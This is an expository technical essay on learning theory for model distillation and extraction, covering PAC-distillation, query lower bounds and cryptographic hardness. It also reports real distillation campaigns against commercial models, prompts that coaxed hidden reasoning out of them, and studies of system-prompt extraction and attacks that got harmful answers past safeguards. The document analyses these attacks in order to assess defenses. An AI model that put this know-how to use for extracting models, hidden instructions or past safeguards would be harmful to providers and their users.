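People who copy language models call the method distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, defines it as training a second model on the outputs of a first so that it learns to replicate the first's knowledge. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

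*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation in a way modeled on PAC learning. The learner receives a source model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ and random inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a model $g$ from a target class $\mathcal{G}$ that disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.

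In PAC learning, the learner sees only the labels $f(x)$ of random inputs, while a PAC-distillation learner is given $f$ itself, for example as a network's weights. The distillation learner can compute the labels from $f$, so distilling is never harder than learning. If the source and target models come from the same class, the learner can output $f$. The problem becomes interesting when the target is a different kind of model, such as a decision tree that people can read.

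Boix-Adserà's main result on cost concerns cases where distillation can reach any accuracy given enough random inputs, with classes that are finite or countable. In these cases, on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random inputs are enough, and no general method can do with fewer. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the expression comes to 300, leaving aside a constant factor. Unlike the number of labeled examples in the first section, this number does not grow with the classes at all. It stays the same even when the target class is impossible to learn from examples.

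This bound counts only the random inputs the learner needs to find out where accuracy matters, not its queries to $f$. A learner who holds the weights can evaluate $f$ as often as it likes, but an attacker pays for every evaluation. The theorem also does not bound computing time. When no model in the target class matches the source well and the learner must find the best available one, it can need many more random inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

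Two of Boix-Adserà's examples show how much depends on the weights. One is the function of $d$ bits that depends on only $k$ of them, which membership queries made much easier to learn in the first section. Distilling it from a network that has learned it takes on the order of

$$k \log d + 2^k \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

evaluations, or about 150 for five relevant bits out of a thousand at 95% confidence, again up to a constant. Brute force on random examples would take on the order of $10^{15}$ steps. The method only feeds inputs to the network and reads the outputs, so an attacker with query access can use it too.

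In the other example, the network has learned a decision tree, and the learner must write it out as a tree of the same size. Doing this with evaluations alone is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Boix-Adserà's algorithm is efficient when the inputs are uniformly random bits, but it reads the activations of the network's internal neurons and assumes that they encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. An attacker who sees only answers can't run it. But the difficulty lies in writing the copy as a small tree, and an attacker who only wants the same answers can use a copy in another form, so the provider has less protection than the hardness result might suggest.

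### Copying a function and copying a capability

Total variation distance and PAC-distillation both measure how closely the copy matches the original. Most people who copy a commercial language model don't need a close match, because they only want their own model to become good at something, such as writing code. They also start from a model that can already read and write, and they supply their own prompts. Each of these differences reduces the number of queries they need and means that the theorems in the earlier sections don't apply.

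Suppose the copier wants a model that solves school math problems. Copying the function would mean matching the probability of every possible wording of every solution, while copying the capability requires only one correct solution per problem, in any wording. Copying the capability is the task accuracy goal from the first section, where the toy lender's Copy C was more accurate than the hidden model because it disagreed with it. A lower bound gives a minimum number of queries a learner needs to tell the hidden function apart from the other candidates, but a copier who would accept any of several candidates doesn't have to tell those apart.

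Real campaigns fit this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one by the Chinese company MiniMax that was still running when Anthropic released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Someone trying to identify the old model's function would have had to start again. Copiers also combine outputs from several models. A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as sources for one company, Moonshot AI. A copy made from several models has no single hidden function $f^*$ to agree with.

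Starting from a pretrained student saves even more. A classical learner must succeed for every function in the class, including implausible ones. Pretraining in effect rules out most functions, such as those that answer in gibberish. If it reduced a trillion candidates to a million, the number of labeled examples given by the formula would fall from 3,063 to 1,682. The guarantee doesn't hold if the hidden function is among those ruled out, but a commercial language model won't be.

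Libon and colleagues train a student, a version of Llama with about three billion parameters, on a teacher model's worked solutions to 5,231 school math problems. That is roughly one answer for every 600,000 parameters, whereas the equation-solving attacks needed about one number from the interface for each unknown. The student needs so little data because it already has useful parameters and only has to adjust them, rather than solve for them.

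Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, build these diminishing returns into an economic model. A copier that trains on $n$ tokens from the original reaches quality

$$q(n) = q_{\max} - \frac{k}{n^t}, \qquad 0 < t < 1 .$$

The constant $k$ must be smaller than the gap between the student's starting quality and the ceiling $q_{\max}$, so a student that starts out better has less to gain. With $t = 1/2$, halving $k$ cuts the tokens needed for the same quality to a quarter. Sen and colleagues assume this formula, based on published scaling laws for language models.

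They also assume that the copy always stays below the original, because it can't contain information that the original lacks. That is reasonable if the copier learns only from one model's raw outputs, but copiers can draw on several models or check the answers they get. They can also sample several answers to the same question. If the original solves a problem in 70% of attempts, four independent attempts include at least one correct solution 99% of the time. A copy trained only on the correct solutions could come to solve such problems more reliably than the original.

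The copier chooses the prompts, so its queries go to the inputs that matter. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The copier sends no queries to the rest of the input space, which a learner of the whole function would also have to query. Because good prompts are expensive to write, Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by two budgets, one for queries and one for distinct prompts. Query complexity measures only the first. They note that researchers who study language model extraction usually assume that the attacker sends each prompt once, which leaves out strategies such as asking again after a wrong answer.

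Some copiers already have a supply of realistic prompts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary of a report by Anthropic, describes seven Chinese labs that fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude. Some also bought transcripts of other customers' conversations from resellers. A copier who buys transcripts makes no queries for that data, so a minimum number of queries per attacker wouldn't apply.

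Requests for grades also differ from membership queries. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it score answers against a rubric. A reward model scores the answers a student proposes, and the student learns to raise those scores through reinforcement learning. Angluin's password example showed that a learner who can submit a guess for correction may need far fewer questions than one who can only ask for labels.

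The content of an answer also affects how much a copier can learn from it. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and providers now often hide it or show only a summary. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and students that saw the exact reasoning did better than students that saw summaries. Copiers have tried to obtain this reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September, describes operators who manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning.

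### Volumes that providers have reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, in exchanges with Claude.

| Attributed to | Source | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three labs |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February 2026 | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
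| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |

The letter's figures come from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The largest number is from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added.

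The accusers made these counts themselves. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and uses its February report to argue for them. The advisory by the three US agencies similarly reports billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024, but at least one of its details can't be right. It says that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out later in 2025.

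Even the largest campaign used far fewer queries than the attacks that recover weights. The label-only attack on a digit classifier with 14,090 weights and offsets took 106 billion queries, about 700 times as many as Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with a much larger model. The comparison is loose, because an exchange can return pages of text and a label-only query returns one class. The goals also differed, since the classifier attack recovered nearly all of a function, while the campaigns only had to improve a model in chosen skills.

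The counts also don't show how many exchanges a copier needs, because some of this traffic may have been wasted and copiers may have made other queries that nobody noticed. DeepSeek's reported volume was about a thousandth of Alibaba's, and the counts don't show how much either company's models improved as a result.

The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter average at most 1,152 per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Knowing the minimum number of queries needed to copy a model would help a provider enforce a limit only if the provider could tell which accounts belong to the same copier.

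## How many queries every learner must make

Counting the copies that a given number of answers can lead to can give a minimum number of queries that holds for every learner. In the earlier example of a rule on a line, the threshold $t$ is somewhere between 0 and 1. A learner who asks $q$ yes-or-no questions can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one copy, so there are at most $2^q$ possible copies. A copy with threshold $s$ is accurate to within 0.001 only if $t$ lies in the stretch of length 0.002 around $s$. It takes 500 such stretches to cover the line from 0 to 1, so $2^q$ must be at least 500 and $q$ at least 9. Binary search reaches this minimum, because nine answers leave a stretch of length 1/512, and its midpoint is less than 0.001 from $t$.

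The same argument works for any class of models once there is a way to measure the distance between two of them. Call the set of all models within $\varepsilon$ of a given one its $\varepsilon$-ball, and let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-balls that together cover the class. A learner who must always end up within $\varepsilon$ of the hidden model needs

$$q \ge \log_2 N(\varepsilon)$$

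yes-or-no answers. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved this for learners who may ask any yes-or-no question at all, such as "is the third weight positive?" For them the bound is also exact. They can number the centers of the balls and ask for the binary digits of the right number. A prediction service answers only questions about labels, so the minimum still holds there, but the true number can be much higher.

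Kulkarni and colleagues show that even a learner allowed to fail half the time saves only about one question, apart from a small change in the size of the balls.

### From 64 weights to a trillion

A halfspace through the origin with 64 inputs is determined by the direction of its weight vector, so the candidates form the surface of a sphere. About $2^{-841.4}$ of that surface lies within 0.0001 of any given direction. (The surface has 63 dimensions, and each contributes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ to the exponent. The shape of the sphere adds the remaining 4.3.) An attacker who receives $q$ yes/no answers can end up with at most $2^q$ different copies, which together are accurate enough for at most a fraction $2^{q-841.4}$ of all directions. Succeeding 95% of the time therefore takes at least 842 queries. The ellipsoid attack used 900 for this accuracy, so no other label-only attack can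 reduce the number by more than about 6%.

This assumes that every direction is equally plausible to the attacker. If the attacker knew that only ten of the 64 weights were nonzero, the minimum would fall to about 160 queries. Yang et al. (2010), in *Bayesian Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, bound the expected number of questions for a learner who starts with such beliefs.

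Richer answers lower the minimum number of queries. An answer with $k$ possible values counts as $\log_2 k$ yes-or-no answers, so a 64-bit score could in principle provide as much information as 64 labels. This lowers the minimum for the halfspace from 842 to 14. Finding the halfspace by solving equations takes 64 queries, so the counting bound is correct but loose here.

For a large language model, suppose there are $10^{12}$ parameters of 8 bits each, which allows $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible settings. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token of an answer is worth at most 16 bits and an answer of 1,000 tokens at most 16,000. Recovering the setting exactly then takes at least

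$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{16{,}000} = 5 \times 10^8$$

answers. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, with 151 million exchanges, would fall short of this even if every token had carried its full 16 bits.

In practice a token carries much less information, because the model's next word is often easy to guess and because sampling adds randomness unrelated to the parameters. In the previous section's example, estimating how often a model begins its reply with "yes" to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 replies, but the result only identifies one of 50 possible ranges, which is less than six bits of information.

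Two other considerations lower the number. Some different settings produce the same function, for example when two neurons in a layer swap places, though for a layer of 10,000 neurons this removes less than 0.02% of the bits. Training matters more because it doesn't produce arbitrary parameters, so an attacker who knew the training data and the code would have far fewer candidates to tell apart.

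Half a billion answers would not be impossibly expensive either. They contain 500 billion tokens, which would cost $5 million at $10 per million tokens. No known method comes close to this minimum, but the minimum alone would not reassure a provider who had spent much more than $5 million on training. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) similarly objects to scores that divide an attack's queries by the number of parameters, because such scores make it hard to compare the cost of the attack with the price of creating the model.

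The calculation also doesn't show that copying a capability requires any queries. Each ball in the counting bound is the set of hidden models for which a particular copy is good enough. For exact recovery, each ball contains only one hidden model. But suppose the copier wants any model that solves 90% of a set of math problems. Such a model is good enough whatever the hidden model's parameters are, so a single ball covers the whole class and the minimum number of queries is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

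The copier still has to find such a model, but can use data from elsewhere. A counting bound measures how much the copier must learn about the specific hidden model, and a copier who only wants a skill may not need to learn anything about that model.

### When most answers rule out almost nothing

Counting arguments give modest lower bounds because they allow for the possibility that each answer could halve the remaining candidates. Much larger bounds arise when every available question has one very likely answer.

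Angluin's password check, which accepts only one string, is the extreme case. For a 20-bit string, the counting bound is 20 queries, but exact identification takes up to 1,048,575, and the first query provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A question such as "is the first bit a 1?" would halve the candidates, but the interface doesn't allow it.

A copy that always outputs no is correct on almost every input, so this large bound protects a provider only if the attacker wants to find the one exceptional input. An attacker looking for the secret phrase that makes a filter let everything through would face the full search, but a copy that lacks the phrase would be good enough for someone who just wants a working filter.

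*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) turns this into a bound on approximate copies, using the example of a hidden interval. It divides the line into $1/\varepsilon$ intervals that each contain a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. One candidate function returns no everywhere, and each of the others returns yes on exactly one interval. When a query returns no, it rules out only the candidate that returns yes on that interval. If the yes interval is chosen at random, a learner has to query about half of the intervals to find it with probability one half. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 500 queries, and the worst case is 999.

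| Hidden model | Goal | Counting bound | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a line | Error at most 0.001 | 9 | 9 |
| Halfspace, 64 inputs | Geometric error at most 0.0001 | 842 | About 900 were enough in one attack |
| One yes among 1,000 intervals | Find the interval | 10 | 999 |
| One yes among $2^{20}$ strings | Find the string | 20 | 1,048,575 |

The interval bound depends heavily on which function the server holds. Dasgupta shows that intervals containing a large share of the inputs are easy to learn. If the hidden interval covers 20% of them, at least one of 14 random queries lands in it with 95% probability, and two binary searches then find its ends. With evenly spread inputs, about 22 more queries locate both ends to within 0.0005 each. The total is about 36 queries, while another model in the same class takes 999. The lower bound only applies to models that approve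 one applicant in a thousand, so a provider whose model approves a fifth of all applicants can't rely on it for protection.

The size of the largest star also gives a general measure of difficulty. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the star number of a class as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a central function and, for each input, another function that differs from the center on that input and none of the others. Thresholds on a line have star number 2. Intervals have an infinite star number because they can be arbitrarily narrow. On a line of length 1, intervals at least 0.1 wide have a star number between 20 and 22.

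Hanneke and Yang prove that when learners pick inputs from a pool and receive correct labels, the number of queries they need grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ if the star number is finite. If the star number is infinite, some hidden functions require on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries, about as many as passive learning.

Nobody has found such a measure for attackers who construct their inputs. Halfspaces in two dimensions have an infinite star number, but an attacker can copy them quickly by binary search on constructed inputs. Wang and Dughmi tried counting the constructed queries needed to settle the labels of a given set of inputs when someone who knows the hidden function chooses the queries. For one class of functions with four linear pieces, two queries chosen this way are always enough. But a learner who doesn't know the function needs a number of queries that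 grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, because the right two are hard to find.

Wang and Dughmi conjecture that a class is easy to copy exactly when some constant number of constructed queries can always halve the possible labelings of a set of inputs. They prove that this property makes a class easy to copy. The converse, which a provider would need to argue that a class without the property is hard to copy, remains open.

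### When the attacker assumes the wrong kind of model

So far the hidden model has belonged to the class the attacker searches. Suppose instead that the server holds a decision tree and the attacker fits a halfspace. Learning theorists write $\nu$ for the lowest error rate any function in the attacker's class can reach against the server's answers. If the best halfspace disagrees with the tree on 5% of inputs, $\nu = 0.05$. The attacker can then only aim for an error of at most $\nu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess over that minimum. Random errors in the answers also count toward $\nu$.

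For a class of VC dimension $d$, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of queries every learner needs in the worst case is at least on the order of

$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) + \min\left\{s, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $s$ is the star number. The second part is the cost of the hidden interval. The first part comes from telling nearly fair coins apart. Imagine a region that contains a fraction $2\nu$ of all inputs, where the answers look like coin flips with a slight preference for yes or no. Any fixed label for the region is wrong about half the time, which produces an error of about $\nu$. If the coins come up yes with probability $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, choosing the wrong label adds $4\nu\gamma$ to the error, so the attacker has to get it right when $\gamma$ exceeds $\varepsilon/4\nu$. Detecting a bias of that size takes on the order of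 $1/\gamma^2$ flips, or $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries up to a constant.

Constructing inputs does not help with this part, because querying any input in the region gives only one more noisy label. Hanneke and Yang state their theorem for learners who choose from a pool. A passive learner does worse in that setting because only a fraction $2\nu$ of random inputs fall in the region.

For 64 inputs and a free offset, $d$ is 65. If we ignore constants and the term in $\delta$, the first part at $\nu = 0.05$ is the following.

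| Copy's total error | Excess error $\varepsilon$ | Active learner | Passive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 65 | 1,300 |
| 6% | 1% | 1,625 | 32,500 |
| 5.1% | 0.1% | 162,500 | 3,250,000 |

Removing the last half of a percentage point of error takes many queries, but the attacker rarely needs to do it. If twice the unavoidable error is acceptable, the mismatch adds no queries. An attacker who wants less error than that can switch to a class that fits better. A real decision tree's answers in the region where the halfspace fails follow a pattern rather than being random, so an attacker who fits a tree can learn the pattern and bring $\nu$ down to zero. The bound limits what a learner can do within a class, so a provider can't rely on it against an attacker who is free to choose the class.

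Until recently, the best general guarantees for active learners in this situation were worse than the first part of the formula by a factor that depends on the class and the inputs, often the disagreement coefficient. To define it, take the best function $h^*$ in the class and all functions that disagree with it on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs. Let $D(r)$ be the probability that a random input is one on which at least one of these functions disagrees with $h^*$. The disagreement coefficient is then

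$$\theta = \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{D(r)}{r}.$$

For the threshold on a line, functions that disagree with $h^*$ on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs have thresholds slightly to the left or right of that of $h^*$, so $D(r) = 2r$ and $\theta = 2$. If $h^*$ outputs no everywhere and the class contains all intervals, every narrow interval is close to $h^*$, and together they cover the whole line. Then $D(r) = 1$ and $\theta = 1/\varepsilon$, the largest possible value. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives $\theta$ on the order of $\sqrt d$ for halfspaces through the origin when the directions of the inputs are evenly spread.

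The coefficient $\theta$ matters for learners that query only inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree. As candidates are eliminated, this set of inputs shrinks quickly if $\theta$ is small, but if $\theta$ is large, the set stays big and the learner queries nearly everything. If $\theta$ were 20 in the example with $\nu = 0.05$, the older guarantee for a 6% error would be about $20 \times 1{,}625 = 32{,}500$ queries, the same as the passive learner's number.

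*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the disagreement coefficient from the leading term. Its algorithm beats passive learning for every class, by a factor proportional to $\nu$, and its leading term is the best possible. In the example, the guarantee drops from 32,500 queries to 1,625, ignoring constants. The coefficient came from a weakness in the earlier algorithms, so a provider who treated the older formula as a lower bound would have overestimated the queries needed to copy the model in this example by a factor of 20.

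The $1/\varepsilon$ part can remain even for an attacker who may ask for more than labels. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* introduces a richer kind of query for which the number needed to learn a halfspace grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided each answer is wrong with at most some fixed probability below one half. Under arbitrary mismatch, a learner still needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of these queries, even for functions that are positive on a single input.

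### Constructed inputs against a pool

Many halfspaces used in practice give one label much more often than the other, because most transactions are not fraud and most mail to a well-protected inbox is not spam. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that get the rarer label. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) compares attackers who must choose inputs from a pool with attackers who can construct them, assuming that the $d$ input features are independent and normally distributed.

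With a pool of $m$ unlabeled inputs, every learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d}{p \log m}$$

labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors, to get the error below $p/2$ on all such halfspaces. The target of $p/2$ makes sense because a copy that always gives the common label already has an error of only $p$. With constructed inputs, an efficient algorithm needs about

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{p}, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\} + d \cdot \mathrm{polylog}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

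queries, where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. The two quantities $d$ and $1/p$ multiply in one case and add in the other. For 1,000 features, a rare label on one input in 1,000 and a pool of a million inputs, the pool bound comes to about 72,000 labels. With constructed inputs, finding a rare example takes about 1,000 queries, and the rest of the work takes 1,000 times a power of a logarithm.

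The factors $1/p$ and $d$ multiply because random inputs in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another. A learner who picks from the pool finds the first rare input after about $1/p$ queries. That input gives hardly any indication of which others in the pool are rare, so finding the next one takes about $1/p$ queries too. The learner needs about $d$ rare inputs before their average points roughly in the direction of the hidden weights. An attacker who can construct inputs needs very few rare examples, because each one can serve as a starting point for further queries that the attacker designs.

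As with Sharma's method, only an enormous pool can overcome this. The pool size $m$ appears inside a logarithm, so it must grow exponentially with a power of $d$ to reduce the number of labels to the number needed with constructed inputs.

Dasgupta describes a milder way for a pool to help, in which only a fraction $\tau$ of it needs to be unusual inputs that the hidden halfspace splits evenly. Binary search on those inputs can locate the rare region, which makes the number of labels logarithmic, though the attacker needs on the order of $1/\tau$ unlabeled inputs. A provider who argues that attackers can't construct inputs therefore also has to show that nobody has a very large or unusually varied collection of them.

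The $1/p$ term disappears for an attacker who already has a few examples with the rare label. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that roughly a constant number of them is enough to leave only the second term. A fraudster already knows some transactions that the bank has blocked, and so may not need to search for the rare label, which is the step that makes the bound large.

Without noise, an attacker can also find rare examples by querying points far outside the range of real inputs, as in the earlier example of the circle. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this trick is fragile. Honest inputs almost never lie that far out, so a server could answer such queries at random without measurably affecting its error on real inputs, and the attacker would again need about $1/p$ queries. Their algorithm does not rely on the trick, and its error is at most a constant times $\nu$, plus $\varepsilon$,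 however the server's answers differ from a halfspace.

### Bits leaked per answer

The counting bound treats every answer as providing its maximum number of bits. A sharper bound would count only the bits that an answer provides about what the attacker wants to know. For a target $T$ and an observed answer $Z$, this is the mutual information $I(Z;T)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $T$ from seeing $Z$. A yes-or-no label provides one bit if the target fully determines it and both values are equally likely. The first query to the 20-bit password check provides about 0.00002 bits.

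Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this to ask how fast any attacker on a language model could succeed. Their headline formula states that an attacker who may fail with probability $\delta$ needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. This can't be right for every target. Suppose $T$ is a fair coin flip and the model's answer reveals it. Then $I(Z;T) = 1$, and for $\delta = 0.01$ the formula demands seven queries, although one is enough. The proof treats $\log_2(1/\delta)$ as the information the attacker must collect, but the uncertainty about a yes-or-no target is never more than one bit.

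Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version that holds up, based on a standard result called Fano's inequality. If the target is one of $K$ equally likely possibilities, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. Take a hidden instruction of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which amounts to about 1,497 bits. If each answer leaks 10 bits and the attacker may fail 5% of the time, the minimum is 143 queries. Real instructions are ordinary sentences, so there are far fewer plausible candidates and the true minimum is lower.

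This version assumes that every answer leaks the same amount and that the answers are independent once the target is fixed. An attacker who adapts can break these assumptions. For example, a service might return one bit of a million-bit secret per query, but only to customers who include the right 20-bit password. Before anyone knows the password, a query leaks about 0.00002 bits on average, so the formula gives a minimum of more than 40 billion queries. But an attacker can find the password in about a million queries and read out the secret in a million more. A safe bound has to use the largest leak per query at any stage of the attack, including after the attacker has gained access.

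Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each attack aimed to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), get a harmful answer past the model's safeguards, or recover articles that the model had been trained to forget. The attacks succeeded after about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the text of the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the scores for each token, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning.

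For attacks that adjusted each query to earlier answers, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attacks with a fixed list of paraphrased prompts didn't follow this pattern. The estimates come from trained neural networks that, by design, tend to underestimate the leak. An estimate that is too low makes the minimum number of queries look higher than it is, so a provider who relies on it could set a query limit too high to be safe.

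None of the three targets is a copy of the model, but the Fano version extends to copying if $T$ stands for the hidden model and $K$ for the number of candidates. With a trillion 8-bit parameters, 16,000 bits per answer and a 5% chance of failure, it gives a minimum of 475 million answers, which is the counting bound with a small allowance for failure. Replacing the 16,000 bits with the number an ordinary answer actually provides about the model's parameters would raise this minimum, but nobody has measured that number. For a copier who wants only a skill, $K$ is the number of hidden models that require different copies. If one copy would work for all of them, $K$ is 1 and the formula gives no minimum.

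## When learning is possible in principle but infeasible to compute

The lower bounds in the last section count the answers an attacker needs but leave out the computation needed to turn them into a model. Suppose a model takes a 128-bit input and returns one bit. The provider used a secret 128-bit key to pick it from a known family of functions, and its answers look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 150 queries the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million. The attacker then has all the information needed to copy the model exactly. But finding the right key by trying all $2^{128}$ of them, at a billion billion keys per second, would take about 11 trillion years.

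An attacker's limited computing time might therefore protect a provider even where few queries suffice. This protection depends on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, whereas the counting bounds hold regardless of the attacker's computing power.

### Functions that look random

Cryptographers call such a family pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the key $s$ can compute $f_s(x)$ quickly. If $s$ is drawn at random and kept secret, no efficient algorithm can tell $f_s$ from a truly random function, which assigns a separate coin flip to every input, even if the algorithm can query any inputs it likes. This means its advantage over guessing must be negligible, or smaller than one over any polynomial in the key length.

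This definition rules out efficient learning, even with membership queries. Suppose an efficient learner could produce copies of these functions that are right on 60% of new inputs. Someone facing an unknown function could run the learner on it, then test the copy on 1,000 random inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, the copy gets about 600 right. If it is truly random, the copy gets about 500 right, because the earlier answers carry no information about the function's outputs on new inputs. Calling the function pseudorandom whenever the score exceeds 550 would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Under the definition, no efficient test can do this, so the learner can't exist.

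The same argument excludes much weaker learners. As Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, state it for functions of $d$ bits, no efficient learner $L$ achieves

$$\Pr_{x,s}[L(x) = f_s(x)] \ge \frac12 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(d)},$$

where the probability covers the random key as well as the random test input. The argument uses only the copy's predictions, so the attacker gains nothing by writing the copy as a different kind of model.

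Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and the usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. The MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a one-way function can be used to build a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and how that generator can be used to build pseudorandom functions.

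The second step uses a construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which starts with the key and a generator that turns 128 bits into 256. Each step applies the generator to the current 128 bits and keeps the left half of the result if the next bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. After 128 steps, the construction outputs the first bit of what remains. The key thus determines $2^{128}$ answers, and each takes only 128 steps to compute.

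Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Checking whether a key fits a list of answers is quick, so if P equaled NP, an attacker could also find the key quickly. A proof that pseudorandom functions exist would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. Cryptographers instead offer a reduction, a proof that anyone who copies the function has also broken the assumption behind it.

### How simple a hard class can be

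Valiant used pseudorandom functions in 1984 to show that no efficient algorithm can learn all Boolean circuits. Providers don't deploy arbitrary circuits, so it matters how simple a class can be and still contain functions this hard to learn. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), studied this question using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it.

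In one hardness argument, the hidden model is a decryption program that takes an encrypted message and returns the bit inside. An attacker can make labeled examples by encrypting known bits, and can query other strings by asking for their decryption. Some encryption schemes remain secure even if an attacker can do all this before guessing the bit in a fresh message. A learner that predicted fresh messages correctly three times out of four would break such a scheme. Hence no efficient learner exists for any class that contains such a scheme's decryption programs.

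Those programs are fairly simple. If factoring certain large numbers is infeasible, the hard classes include Boolean formulas and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, so these circuits resemble small neural networks. A small change to a class can make it hard to learn. With membership queries, a learner can efficiently learn formulas that use each variable only once, but under the same assumption it cannot efficiently learn formulas that join three of these with AND. Angluin and Kharitonov left the case of two open.

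Angluin and Kharitonov also describe classes for which membership queries, where the attacker constructs the inputs, don't help. Any hidden rule can be changed to return yes only if the input also carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the owner of a private key can produce. The random examples that the attacker receives come with signatures. An attacker who constructs a new input can't sign it, so the answer is no whatever the original rule would have returned, and the attacker can learn only from the random examples. Formulas that join many ORs with AND can include their own signature check. Angluin and Kharitonov conclude that, if strong enough one-way functions exist, these formulas are either learnable without membership queries or not learnable even with them.

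For neural networks there is a complication, because they accept any real number. An attacker might learn something by sending 0.5 to a function that expects 0 or 1. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues close this gap with a construction by Daniely and Vardi, which wraps a pseudorandom function $f_s$ in extra layers:

$$F(z) = \max\big(f_s(N_1(z)) - N_2(z),\ 0\big).$$

$N_1$ turns each number in $z$ into 0 if it is negative and 1 if it is positive, except on a narrow ramp around zero, which is needed because a ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1. $N_2$ is at least 1 whenever some number falls on that ramp, which forces the output to zero, and it is 0 when all the numbers are well away from the ramp. As a result, $F(z)$ depends only on known quantities and on the value of $f_s$ at a string of bits, so an attacker learns nothing more from real-valued queries than from queries in bits. The neurons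 that contain the key switch on or off only where the output is already zero, so they don't create the creases in the output that attacks look for when recovering a network piece by piece.

The hardness then carries over from $f_s$ to the network. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, nobody who is given $g^a$ and $g^b$ in a suitable number system can efficiently tell $g^{ab}$ from a random power of $g$. If this holds, threshold circuits with four layers can compute pseudorandom functions. The wrapper adds two layers, so for ReLU networks with six hidden layers and normally distributed inputs, no efficient learner with queries can always reach a mean squared error of 1/16, even if it sees exact outputs. A copy that always answered one half would have an error of about 1/4.

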